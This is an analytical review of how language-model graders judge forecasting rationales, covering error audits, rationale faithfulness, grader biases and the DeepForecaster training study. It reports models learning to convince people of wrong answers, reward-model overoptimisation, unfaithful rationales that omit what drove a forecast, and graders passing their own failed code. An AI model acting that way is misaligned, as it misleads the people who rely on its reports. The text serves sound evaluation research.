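Chai and colleagues looked for mistakes in 150 records of agents forecasting 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and checked the errors by hand. Each record, or trajectory, contains the agent's searches, reasoning and forecast. Agents overstated evidence, reasoned illogically, or changed their probabilities without enough support. Some also treated forecasting as a search task, as if the answer were already online.

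Agents with errors in their trajectories predicted the correct outcome about as often as agents without them. The researchers concluded that outcomes can't reveal errors in reasoning, and then trained models on grades instead.

The same result could support the opposite conclusion. The errors may harm forecasts even though outcomes are too noisy to show it in such a small sample. Or they may make little difference, in which case a grade that penalises them would be a poor guide to accuracy. We would need an audit with more questions to know which is true.

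Thirty questions are too few to rule out a useful difference. Suppose that half of the 150 trajectories contained errors and that agents were right about 70% of the time, which is close to what several of them achieved on later Polymarket questions. If the trajectories were independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/75 + 1/75)) = 0.075

A gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to stand out from chance by the usual two standard errors.

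But the 150 trajectories were not independent, because they covered only 30 questions, an average of five per question, and all trajectories on a question had the same outcome. In the worst case, the agents on each question would all succeed or all fail, and either all or none of them would make errors. The sample would then be equivalent to 30 independent forecasts, and the gap would have to reach about 33 points. The real threshold was probably between these figures.

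The human results suggest how large a gap to expect. Suppose making an error were correlated with being wrong as strongly as the EQM composite was with the accuracy of single forecasts in ACE (0.19). Agents that made errors would then be right about 17 percentage points less often. Even with 150 independent trajectories, the measured gap would exceed 15 points only about 60% of the time. Detecting a gap of 5 points by the same two-standard-error rule would take more than 1,300 independent forecasts.

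Counting forecasts only as right or wrong also misses some of the harm from overstated evidence. An agent that overstates its evidence might move from 70% to 95% on an event that has a 70% chance of happening. It still predicts the same outcome, but its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.27. In a separate test by Chai and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and the open model Qwen3.6 were each right on 69.8% of 126 questions, yet their Brier scores were 0.205 and 0.221. A repeat of the audit should therefore compare Brier scores, preferably between agents answering the same questions.

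Individual cases show that some errors do matter. One of the researchers' agents gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 during a particular week, because it had found a report of a higher price. It later found that only prices after the market on the question was created counted, and lowered its forecast to 58% and eventually to 45%. The event did not happen. A grader who read the rules carefully could have caught this mistake before the question resolved.

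### Does the text show how the forecast was made?

A rationale is faithful if it describes what led to the forecast. A model's rationale can be sensible and relevant but still unfaithful. In a common test, researchers include a hint about the answer in a question. Models often switch to the suggested answer and then write an argument that never mentions the hint.

In forecasting, memory could work like such a hint. In the WorldReasoner study, GPT-5.4 answered 120 questions without search. It was right on 83% of the 65 that opened before its training data ended, but on only 53% of the 55 that opened later. The older questions may have been easier, but the model may also have remembered relevant news. A model that half-remembers an outcome can give a plausible argument from base rates and incentives, and a grader could not tell that the argument had little influence on the forecast.

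People also justify choices after making them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Human forecasters may likewise settle on 20% from a hunch and then look for reasons to write down.

*TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning is connected to its output. The system, also called TimeOmni-o1, combines a language model with a separate model that forecasts number series, such as electricity demand or traffic. The language model reads the past data and a description of an event, such as a heatwave or a public holiday, then writes out its reasoning, ending with an instruction that describes how the series should behave. The forecasting model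 uses the language model's internal representation of all this to produce the numbers.

In one test, GPT-5.4 graded how well a model's reasoning supported its output, on a scale of 1 to 5. For comparison, it also graded mismatched pairs, in which the reasoning came from a different case. The test included both forecasts and questions about existing data, such as which type of fault a sensor reading showed.

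| Task | Reasoning with its own output | Mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about existing data | 4.72 | 1.45 |
| Forecasts | 3.26 | 2.53 |

The model's reasoning was clearly specific to each case when it answered questions about existing data, but it was much less closely linked to the answer when the model made forecasts. The average grade for forecasts was only a little above 3, the score for a forecast that went in the direction the text described but got some detail clearly wrong. Mismatched pairs scored 2.53, which means that much of the text was general enough to partly fit a forecast it was not written for.

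A good match doesn't show that the reasoning came before the answer, because a justification written afterwards would match too. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by comparing right and wrong answers to the questions about existing data. They argued that after-the-fact reasoning would support both equally well. Support averaged 4.90 for right answers and 4.43 for wrong ones, and it was lower for wrong answers in all 12 subject areas.

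This is weak evidence, because wrong answers may be harder to justify even after the fact. The grader's prompt also included a reference explanation of the correct answer. The grader was instructed to ignore whether the answer was right, but it may still have marked down reasoning that disagreed with the reference.

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the forecast changes. The researchers replaced the sentence in the instruction that described the size of the coming peak with each of five others, ranging from "only a small fraction of the series' typical high level" to well above the typical highs. They reran the forecasting model with each version and changed nothing else.

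Editing the text changed the forecasts, usually in the same direction as the edit. The order of the five predicted peaks had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the order of the five sentences. The peak was higher with the highest description than with the lowest in 97% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The result is weak evidence about ordinary model rationales, however, because TimeOmni-o1 passes its text to the forecasting model by design. The researchers also edited reasoning that another model had written for the training and test data, not TimeOmni-o1's own. And they changed only a conclusion. In an ordinary rationale, this would be like changing "so this is unlikely" to "so this is very likely" just before the model gives its probability. An edit like that should change the probability, so the result doesn't show whether the arguments before the conclusion matter.

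Researchers could test whether a forecast depends on the evidence in its rationale by editing that evidence. Suppose a model writes that governments of a certain kind have fallen in 5% of past years, then gives a 6% chance that one will fall this year. A researcher could change the base rate to 40%, remove the sentences after it and have the model finish the rationale. If the model still gives about 6%, the base rate probably didn't affect the original forecast. If the forecast rises, the model can use the base rate, although it may have reached its original forecast in another way.

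In some systems, what the model writes is more likely to affect its forecast. Chai and colleagues designed agents that periodically record their evidence, reasoning and current probabilities in a notebook. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the notebook. Later forecasts therefore depend more on text that a grader can read, but the agent can still use what it learned in training or give a probability that doesn't follow from its notes.

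### When unfaithful text still permits a useful grade

A rationale's grade can predict accuracy even if the rationale doesn't describe how the forecaster actually chose the number. Some of the forecasters in ACE presumably wrote their reasons after choosing a number, and the EQM composite still predicted their accuracy. The same could be true of models, but researchers would have to confirm it on resolved questions, using the same kind of model under the same conditions.

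A rationale can still be a sound and useful argument even if it doesn't reflect how the model arrived at its forecast. If it cites a correct base rate and explains why this case should be close to it, a reader can check both claims and decide whether they support the forecast. But this only works for reasons the reader can verify, and the model may have left out an important reason against the forecast.

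Faithfulness matters more when conditions change. If a model forecasts well mainly by staying close to market prices but writes careful arguments about politics, its grades and accuracy will both be high, and the grades will look like a good sign of skill. On a question with no market, though, the model has to rely on its own reasoning, which the earlier results did not really test. The same problem arises if the model did well by recalling outcomes in its training data and then has to forecast events after that data ends.

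Researchers can check for this by giving a model the same questions with and without market prices, using only questions that opened after its training data ended. If removing the prices makes the Brier scores much worse but the grades stay high, the forecasts depended on the market more than the rationales showed.

Rationales also need to be faithful if graders are to find out why a forecast failed. If the rationale for a bad forecast cites an outdated poll but the model really copied the market, correcting the poll won't improve its next forecast. To give the model useful feedback, a grader needs to know which parts of the rationale affected the forecast, and a high grade for the text doesn't show that.

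## Do length and fluent machine prose mislead graders?

Length and fluent prose can both mislead graders, but how much depends on the grader and the test. Four preferences can raise a rationale's grade even if its reasoning is no better:

- a preference for length, when the extra words add nothing
- a preference for style, such as neat formatting or a confident tone, when the content is the same
- self-preference, when a model grader favours text from itself or from its own family (related models, usually from one developer)
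- a preference for machine text, when a grader favours text by any language model over text by a person.

These preferences need different remedies. Replacing a grader with a model from another family can reduce self-preference, but it won't help if all the models give machine text higher scores.

The clearest result from forecasting itself is that human tournament raters prefer long rationales. Nearly all the experiments on model graders used other kinds of writing, such as news summaries, product descriptions and answers to general questions. These experiments show what can go wrong, but the effects could be larger or smaller when models grade forecasting rationales.

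### Longer texts

By 2023, researchers had found that model graders often preferred longer answers, and some newer models still do. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four graders, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner. When the researchers kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that share fell to 57%.

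Part of the original 74% may have been deserved, because a longer summary has room for more facts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length more directly by expanding 50 answers to nearly three times their length, so that a fair grader should have called a tie. Another test compared plain prose with the same content formatted in markdown, using the headings, bullet points and bold type common in chatbot answers. Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

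| Grader | Preference for longer answers | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five graders clearly preferred the longer answers. The other two had small negative scores, which chance could explain with only 50 pairs. But all five gave content some weight, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time when the shorter one was the same answer cut off partway.

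Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict this. They tested 21 graders, including several released in early 2026, on pairs of answers to general questions. For every grader, the difference in length had a correlation of less than 0.011 with the verdict. Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models showed a strong preference for length in the other test but almost none in this one, so the results don't differ simply because newer models have lost that preference.

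The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of answers. In Soumik's pairs, graders had little except length to choose by. Norman and colleagues used answers that also differed in quality, so quality could decide most verdicts. Their measure would also be close to zero if graders preferred longer answers but those answers happened to be worse. Length may therefore matter most when graders see no other clear difference, which is likely to be common with rationales from careful forecasters.

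GPT-4o was also the main grader for the EQMs, so its near-neutral scores are reassuring there. But a checklist can favour length even if the grader doesn't, because a longer text has more chances to show each pattern. Karvetski and colleagues found an average of 10.7 patterns per rationale in their main ACE sample and 13.5 in the much longer rationales that people had rated, although the forecasts with the longer rationales were no better. The composite score limits this problem by subtracting points for bad patterns, which longer rationales also have more chances to show.

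### Polish and confidence

Regardless of direction, formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five graders and a similar effect on the fifth, Llama. To check whether markdown made the answers better, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The check was small, but it suggests that most of the graders favored formatting more than human readers did.

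Most ACE rationales are too short for headings or bullet points to matter much. Formatting would matter more in a tournament that mixed human forecasters with language models, because the models' rationales would often be neatly laid out.

Precise detail can also give a false impression of quality. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an "accuracy bias", in which models favour answers that look more precise even when the precision is wrong. A forecaster who writes that such governments fall in 23.7% of cases may seem to have done more research than one who writes "about a quarter", but the extra precision is no use if the 23.7% comes from a badly chosen set of cases.

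In 11 experiments that the psychologists Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported in 2018, advisers gained from sounding confident in their judgment, but not from claiming that the outcome was certain. The advice was about uncertain events, such as sports results. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

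This fits the results from ACE reasonably well, where raters, who saw only the text, neither rewarded nor penalised extreme confidence. Readers may prefer a rationale that argues firmly for 70% to one that argues for the same number but begins "I honestly don't know". Yet forecasters in ACE who complained that a situation was too complex to predict were slightly more accurate than others, so readers who dislike such admissions may sometimes mark down the better forecaster.

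We know less about how model graders respond to tone. Soumik's style test changed the formatting but not how confident the wording was. In a similar test for forecasting, researchers would give a grader two rationales with the same facts and probability, one worded firmly and the other tentatively, and compare the grades.

### Machine prose and a model's own prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked language models to choose between products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They ran a similar test with abstracts of scientific papers. The models weren't told who had written each text, but they usually chose the item with the machine-written description.

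The study's published version (2025) added film summaries and used five models as both writers and choosers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's 21,828 valid choices to test whether models prefer machine text in general or their own text in particular. Models chose products with GPT-4 descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them only 36% of the time.

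Models showed little sign of an extra preference for their own prose. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser favored machine text, Żatuchin estimated the extra preference at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but it would almost certainly have detected one of ten. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business. The data are public. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

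A preference for machine text isn't always a mistake. In the 2024 version of the study, people also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts to the originals, choosing them 60% of the time, and GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people don't always prefer human writing, particularly when they can't tell where a text came from. The product descriptions are stronger evidence of bias because people and models disagreed sharply about them.

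Other researchers have found more self-preference. The main difficulty in measuring it is that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed how much this can distort results in *Who Judges Matters*, a study of four families of open models. The obvious measure is how much more a grader supports its own family than others. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers, so it mostly identified the families that wrote good answers.

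The researchers therefore compared how different graders judged the same family's answers. Each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's grader than from the other three. Familiarity seems to explain much of this gap. On average, graders found each word or word fragment in their own family's text about twice as predictable as in other text. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the estimated effect of sharing a family shrank by 61%.

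The bias also varies from model to model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favoured text from models in their own family, but that Llama and Mistral graders did not. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. More capable models were not reliably fairer. By Żatuchin's count, eight of the 20 favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers.

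Some earlier reports of self-preference were probably exaggerated. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the usual way of measuring self-preference. Żatuchin reports that only about half of the earlier findings passed their check.

Self-preference hardly matters for rationales written by people, unless they use a model to help them write. A preference for machine text could matter a great deal in a contest between people and models, because it could raise every model's grade. If the contest is only among models, self-preference is the greater concern.

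### Why forecasting is exposed

A grader can run code or work out a sum, but it has no answer to check a forecast about next year's election against. Although it can check facts and arithmetic, most of the grade has to come from how the argument reads.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that graders can do much better when a question has a checkable answer. Claude Opus 4.6, one of their strongest graders, had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with 0.49 for agreement with human preferences about general answers. Part of that gap probably comes from people disagreeing with one another. A correct answer also helps only if the grader can recognise it, and GPT-4o's kappa on the objective questions was 0.31.

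Good forecasting rubrics also give credit for considering both sides, recognising uncertainty and allowing for surprises. A fluent writer can produce text with these features without much thought. For example, a forecaster might write, "Past crises point in both directions, and although the government looks stable, a sudden shock could change the picture." This mentions past cases, a counterargument and a possible surprise, but it names no crisis, gives no frequency and would fit almost any country.

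One pattern on the EQM list, FOG Based, subtracts points for vague generalities, but this helps only if the grader notices that the sentence is empty. The grader may also credit the sentence for Dialectical Reasoning, so the score depends on how the two patterns are weighted.

### Adjusting for length

A simple correction is to compare each grade with the usual grade for a text of that length. Suppose a regression across all the forecasters in a tournament gives

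expected grade = 2 + 0.16 × √(number of words)

on a scale from 1 to 5. Maya's rationales are about 100 words long, and Tom's are about 25.

| Forecaster | Words | Average grade | Expected grade | Adjusted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 100 | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Tom | 25 | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |

The adjusted grade is the average grade minus the expected one. Maya is ahead on the original grades, but Tom is ahead after the adjustment because he gets unusually good grades for someone who writes so little.

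Whether Tom should be ahead depends on why Maya writes more. If she pads her rationales, the adjustment rightly removes the benefit. If she writes more because she looks up more past cases, the adjustment penalises her for work that probably improves her forecasts. Clear, thorough writing may reflect clear, thorough thinking. In ACE, the length of a forecaster's rationales had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy.

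The cost can be estimated. If grades have a correlation of r₁ with accuracy, length has a correlation of r₂ with accuracy, and r₁₂ is the correlation between grades and length, the adjusted grades have a correlation with accuracy of

(r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / √(1 − r₁₂²)

In ACE, human ratings of forecasters had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy, and length had a correlation of 0.24 with accuracy. If the correlation between ratings and length is 0.62, as it was for single rationales, adjusting the ratings for length would lower their correlation with accuracy from 0.40 to about 0.32. This estimate is rough because the three figures come from different samples. For single forecasts, where length had almost no link with accuracy, the same adjustment would raise the correlation slightly.

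It is safer to use resolved questions to determine how much length should count. In the ACE figures for forecasters, the best weighting of ratings and length gives length a weight close to zero, so a tournament meant to find good forecasters might do best not to adjust the ratings for length.

Controlling for style carries the same risk. Figures and quotations make a rationale look impressive, but they may also be its evidence, so removing everything associated with them could remove much of what the grader should reward. Polish is not a dependable sign of skill either, since Zong and colleagues found that accurate forecasters wrote prose harder to read.

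Organisers could instead set a word limit before anyone writes. This removes most differences in length without a statistical model, but it may force forecasters to leave out a useful counterargument. Language models' drafts also need checking, because they often miss a target length. In the news experiment, one model's first drafts came within 10% of the target only 7% of the time, so Zarei and colleagues used a word counter and sent drafts back until they fitted.

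Once the summaries were about the same length, the order in which graders saw them had a large effect. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the layout. Disagreements between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when graders could declare a tie and had to compare the summaries on one criterion at a time. EQM grading avoids this problem because the grader sees only one rationale at a time.

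### Rewriting rationales and hiding their authors

Another correction is to have a model rewrite every rationale in the same plain format before grading. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried something similar with answers to general instructions. They measured self-preference as the difference between the win rate a model gave its own answers and the win rate a panel of other models gave the same answers. Rewriting both sets of answers in one style reduced this difference from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

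The common styles in that experiment were "attractive" and "humorous", so it doesn't show how well a plain format would work. All the original answers came from models. Rewriting human rationales would put them into machine prose, which might remove a disadvantage against models but could also change their meaning. If "I doubt it" becomes "this is unlikely", the forecaster sounds more certain. A model might also supply a missing step in the argument, and the grader would then credit the forecaster with the model's reasoning.

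Someone should therefore compare a sample of the rewritten rationales with the originals, especially their numbers, sources and expressions of doubt. Grading both versions on resolved questions would show whether the rewriting removed useful information. If grades for the rewritten versions predict accuracy less well, some of the style was informative.

Hiding authorship is easier and less risky. Żatuchin's review describes an experiment by Chae and colleagues in which merely labelling a text as the grader's own changed its scores. Removing names and labels prevents that, but readers may still recognise the source from the prose. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, 19 people identified with 87.6% accuracy whether texts came from a person or a model. Model graders don't need to identify the source to favour machine text, since Laurito and colleagues' models favoured it without labels.

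### Using several graders or narrower questions

A panel of graders from different model families can reduce self-preference because no single family decides every grade. But in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

Averaging a panel's grades doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. If every model gives machine prose higher grades, adding more models will make the grades more consistent but not fairer. Adding human graders might reduce the bias toward machine prose, although people have their own preference for longer rationales.

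In ACE, averaging GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's EQM scores gave a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, the same as GPT-4o alone. For forecasters, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for Gemini alone. This suggests that a second model adds little when self-preference isn't a problem. It doesn't test whether a panel reduces self-preference, because the forecasters were people.

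Graders can also answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall impression. Style has less effect on the answer to "Does the rationale state how often similar events have happened?" than on the answer to "How good is this reasoning?" *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much less self-preference with yes-or-no questions than when graders chose between two answers. But some remained even for criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether an answer contained no commas.

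The bias was especially strong for code. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The cause may be repeated error rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when grading. Similarly, a model that wrongly believes a treaty is still in force may base a forecast on the treaty and then, as grader, accept the argument as factual.

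Broader criteria allowed more bias. On medical conversations, self-preference changed models' overall scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. A majority vote by models from five families reduced the bias in the tests with checkable criteria but did not eliminate it. Most of that benefit came from including good graders rather than from the variety of families.

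Breaking one judgment into several can help even without yes-or-no questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues had graders compare answers one dimension at a time, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

The criteria still need careful wording. *When Rubrics Backfire* shows that harmless-looking edits to a rubric can reduce a grader's accuracy by up to 27.9% on the material it is meant to grade, without changing its results on standard tests.

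Yes-or-no answers also discard some information. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced their three-point EQM scale to whether each pattern was present, the correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts fell from 0.19 to between 0.16 and 0.17. This small loss might be worth accepting if the simpler questions made the grades less sensitive to style, but they didn't test that.

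## What happens when forecasters are trained or rewarded to score well?

When forecasters have a reason to aim for high grades, their grades can rise much faster than their accuracy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Still, one language model that researchers trained on grades in 2026 did become a better forecaster. Most of the known correlations between grades and accuracy come from people who weren't writing for the grader, so they don't show what would happen if a high grade earned a prize or shaped a model's training.

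### Choosing rationales and improving them

Suppose a rationale's grade depends on two things:

grade = 0.3 × skill + 0.95 × presentation

Presentation means anything that raises the grade without improving the forecast, such as fluent prose. Skill and presentation are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the two weights add up to about 1, so the grade also has a standard deviation of about 1, and its correlation with skill is 0.30. The weights are made up, but a correlation of 0.30 is realistic.

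Now suppose an organiser has 100 existing rationales and picks the one with the highest grade. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected skill is that figure multiplied by the correlation:

0.30 × 2.51 ≈ 0.75 standard deviations above average

Someone at that level is more skilled than about 77% of forecasters. The winner's presentation is further above average than their skill, at about 2.4 standard deviations, but choosing by grade still finds a good forecaster.

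The result is very different if forecasters can change what they write. Let a be the amount by which a forecaster improves their skill, and b the amount by which they improve their presentation. Assume that the cost of effort rises with the square of each improvement, so every further step is harder, and that skill costs ten times as much to improve. The forecaster chooses a and b to maximise

0.3a + 0.95b − c(10a² + b²)

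where c is how much they mind the effort. At the best choice, a little more of either improvement would add exactly as much to the grade as it costs, so

0.3 = 20ca, which gives a = 0.015/c

0.95 = 2cb, which gives b = 0.475/c

Dividing b by a gives 31.7, so presentation improves about 32 times as much as skill. A bigger prize, like a smaller c, increases both improvements but leaves their ratio unchanged.

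If a forecaster's grade rises by one point in this way, their skill rises by only 0.03. Among the original rationales, a grade one point higher went with skill 0.30 higher. Anyone who relied on the old relationship would overestimate the improvement about ninefold.

If all forecasters improve their presentation by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and the correlation remains 0.30, even though their forecasts are hardly any better. If some work much harder on presentation than others, the correlation falls. For example, it drops to about 0.19 if the improvements in presentation have a standard deviation of 1.3 and are unrelated to starting levels.

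The tenfold difference in effort is only an assumption, and sometimes skill will be easy to improve. A forecaster who keeps overlooking deadlines can fix that quickly, which should improve both the grade and the forecasts. But once forecasters have fixed the easy mistakes, improving the text will often be easier than improving the forecast.

### Evidence from training for approval

Developers often train language models by having people rate or compare their answers, then making the kinds of answer people like more likely. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effect of this training when answers are hard to check. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

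The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Those people could have found the right answer with more time to check, which readers of a forecast can't do.

Model graders can fail in a similar way. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large model's ratings as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller graders to imitate them. They then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the smaller graders. The large model's ratings rose at first, but with further optimisation they fell while the smaller graders' scores kept rising. The decline came later when the trained graders were larger. Early gains from training on grades are therefore not a good reason to continue, because further training can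 do harm.

Something similar but milder has happened with human forecasters. In the ACE accountability experiment, the process group, which earned half of its score from readers' ratings, was the least accurate of the three trained groups. A prize for good comments might have a similar effect. The average forecaster in the process group scored only 0.018 worse on the doubled Brier scale than the average forecaster in the outcome group, but the gap between the groups' averaged forecasts was larger, at 0.053.

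### DeepForecaster: a model trained on grades

Chai and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training on grades can work. After auditing agents' errors, they used grades to train a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they called DeepForecaster. The training never used the outcome of a question.

The grades came from a rubric called SEIPH, after its five dimensions:

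- **Search:** whether the agent looks for information that could change its forecast, and stops when more would add little.
- **Evidence:** whether its sources are reliable, current and independent of one another.
- **Inference:** whether it separates facts from assumptions and considers other scenarios.
- **Probability:** whether its probabilities follow from the evidence and start from something sensible, such as a base rate or a market price.
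- **History:** whether its notebook preserves the evidence accurately, including evidence that conflicts with the forecast.

Another language model, GLM-5.2, graded each dimension on three criteria, scoring each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The researchers instructed it not to make its own forecast and not to reward length, self-praise or use of the rubric's vocabulary.

The agent works in segments, each of which ends when it updates its notebook or gives its final forecast. The grader scores each segment separately. A dimension's score is the total for its three criteria divided by 6, and U is the average of the five dimension scores. The reward is then

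reward = U, if the segment contains no critical violation

reward = −1, if it contains one or more

Critical violations include fabricated facts, distorted notes, invalid probabilities, and forecasting the wrong event or date. For example, a segment with totals of 5, 4, 5, 3 and 6 gets a reward of 23/30, or 0.77. If the grader finds one invented statistic in it, the reward falls to −1.

The model first learned to imitate example trajectories on 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 had screened these examples for faults such as fabricated facts and mismatched dates, but the researchers did not select them by whether the forecast was right. The model then made four attempts at each of 680 more questions during reinforcement learning, which made highly rewarded kinds of behaviour more likely.

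The researchers tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same question with one another.

The PPO version had a Brier score of 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of live questions drawn from prediction markets and data series. On 126 Polymarket questions, it scored 0.147. These were the best Brier scores of any AI agent compared, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model about 45 times as large. Polymarket's prices were more accurate, at 0.134.

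The trained model also became more reliable when it was confident. Before training, Qwen3.6 gave more than 80% confidence to 42% of its Polymarket forecasts, but only 77% of those were right. The PPO version gave more than 90% confidence to 26 forecasts, and all 26 were right. The sample is small, and a forecaster who was right 89% of the time would get all 26 right about once in 20 tries. But a model that had only learned to sound better probably would not have improved in this way.

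GLM-5.2 itself scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions, although it forecast without a notebook. Training with a grader may therefore produce a model that forecasts better than the grader does.

### How much did the grades contribute?

The researchers also trained and tested versions without some of these components. In the table, "single context" means the agent keeps all its searches and reasoning in one growing record and gets one grade for the whole trajectory. Lower Brier scores are better.

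| Setup | Training | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single context | None | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Single context | Grades (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Single context | Grades (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Notebook | None | Missed deadline | 0.193 |
| Notebook | Examples only | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Notebook | Examples, then grades (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Notebook | Examples, then grades (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |

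For the two single-context versions trained on grades, Chai and colleagues report only the gap between each version's Brier score on Polymarket and the market's own. The figures here are that gap added to the market's score of 0.134.

On Polymarket, most of DeepForecaster's improvement came before any training on grades. The notebook and the examples lowered its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.162, and training on grades then lowered it by another 0.015 with PPO or 0.002 with GRPO. On ForecastBench, training on grades helped more, lowering the score from 0.192 to 0.151 with PPO or 0.176 with GRPO.

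Training on the same rubric made one model worse. After PPO training, the single-context model's Polymarket score worsened from 0.221 to 0.238, and it was right on 82 questions instead of 88. Chai and colleagues attribute the better results with a notebook to more frequent feedback, since the agent gets a grade for each segment. That is plausible, but GRPO improved the single-context model on both benchmarks with only one grade per trajectory. The rubric alone can't easily explain why PPO did better than GRPO with a notebook but worse without one.

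Chance may explain several of these differences. Suppose, as a reasonable guess, that the gap between two versions' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Two standard errors would then be 0.036 for 126 questions and 0.026 for 229. Of the improvements from training on grades, only those for PPO with a notebook on ForecastBench (0.041) and GRPO without one on Polymarket (0.059) exceed two standard errors. The others could be due to chance, as could the case where training did harm. These thresholds would be higher if any of the questions were related.

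Training also made the agents write more. On questions from FutureX, another live benchmark, the average trajectory grew from 41,400 tokens after training on examples alone to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. Most of the increase was reasoning. More reasoning may improve a forecast even if the reasoning is no better, so to separate the two effects, the researchers would need to let the model trained only on examples reason for equally long. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because the GRPO version wrote more than the PPO version but had worse Brier scores on both benchmarks in the table.

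The agents may also have learned to follow prediction markets. A market price counts as a sensible starting point under the rubric, and the agents could find prices online. One question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO version began at 4%, then learned that a central character was half leprechaun and found a high price on Polymarket. It raised its forecast to 94%, citing the price, and the event happened. The update was sensible, but some of the agents' accuracy may come from the market rather than from better reasoning, as with the models on Prophet Arena.

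More basically, the researchers didn't train the same model on outcomes for comparison. They argue that outcomes are slow and noisy, but the training questions they wrote themselves resolved within three to seven days, so they could have waited for the answers. Without that comparison, the results can't show that grades are a better training signal than outcomes. It would also be useful to test a much simpler reward that only penalised critical violations. If it worked as well, the fifteen criteria would be unnecessary.

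Chai and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, any test of whether GLM-5.2's grades agree with those of human experts or correlate with accuracy. They could check for a correlation with accuracy simply by grading the trajectories on the resolved questions and seeing whether those with better grades have lower Brier scores, both before and after training. For now, the evidence for the rubric is that some models trained on it improved.

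These results all concern very short horizons. The Polymarket questions were due to resolve the day after the forecast, and the ForecastBench questions resolved within about two and a half weeks. Training was also brief, at roughly 136 updates, and the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point. Training may have ended before gaming became a problem.

### Noisy outcomes or biased grades?

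Chai and colleagues give a mathematical argument for training on grades. An ideal grade would equal the change in a forecast's expected final score over one segment. Training on it would push the model in the same direction, on average, as training on outcomes, but with less noise, because luck in how the event turned out would no longer matter.

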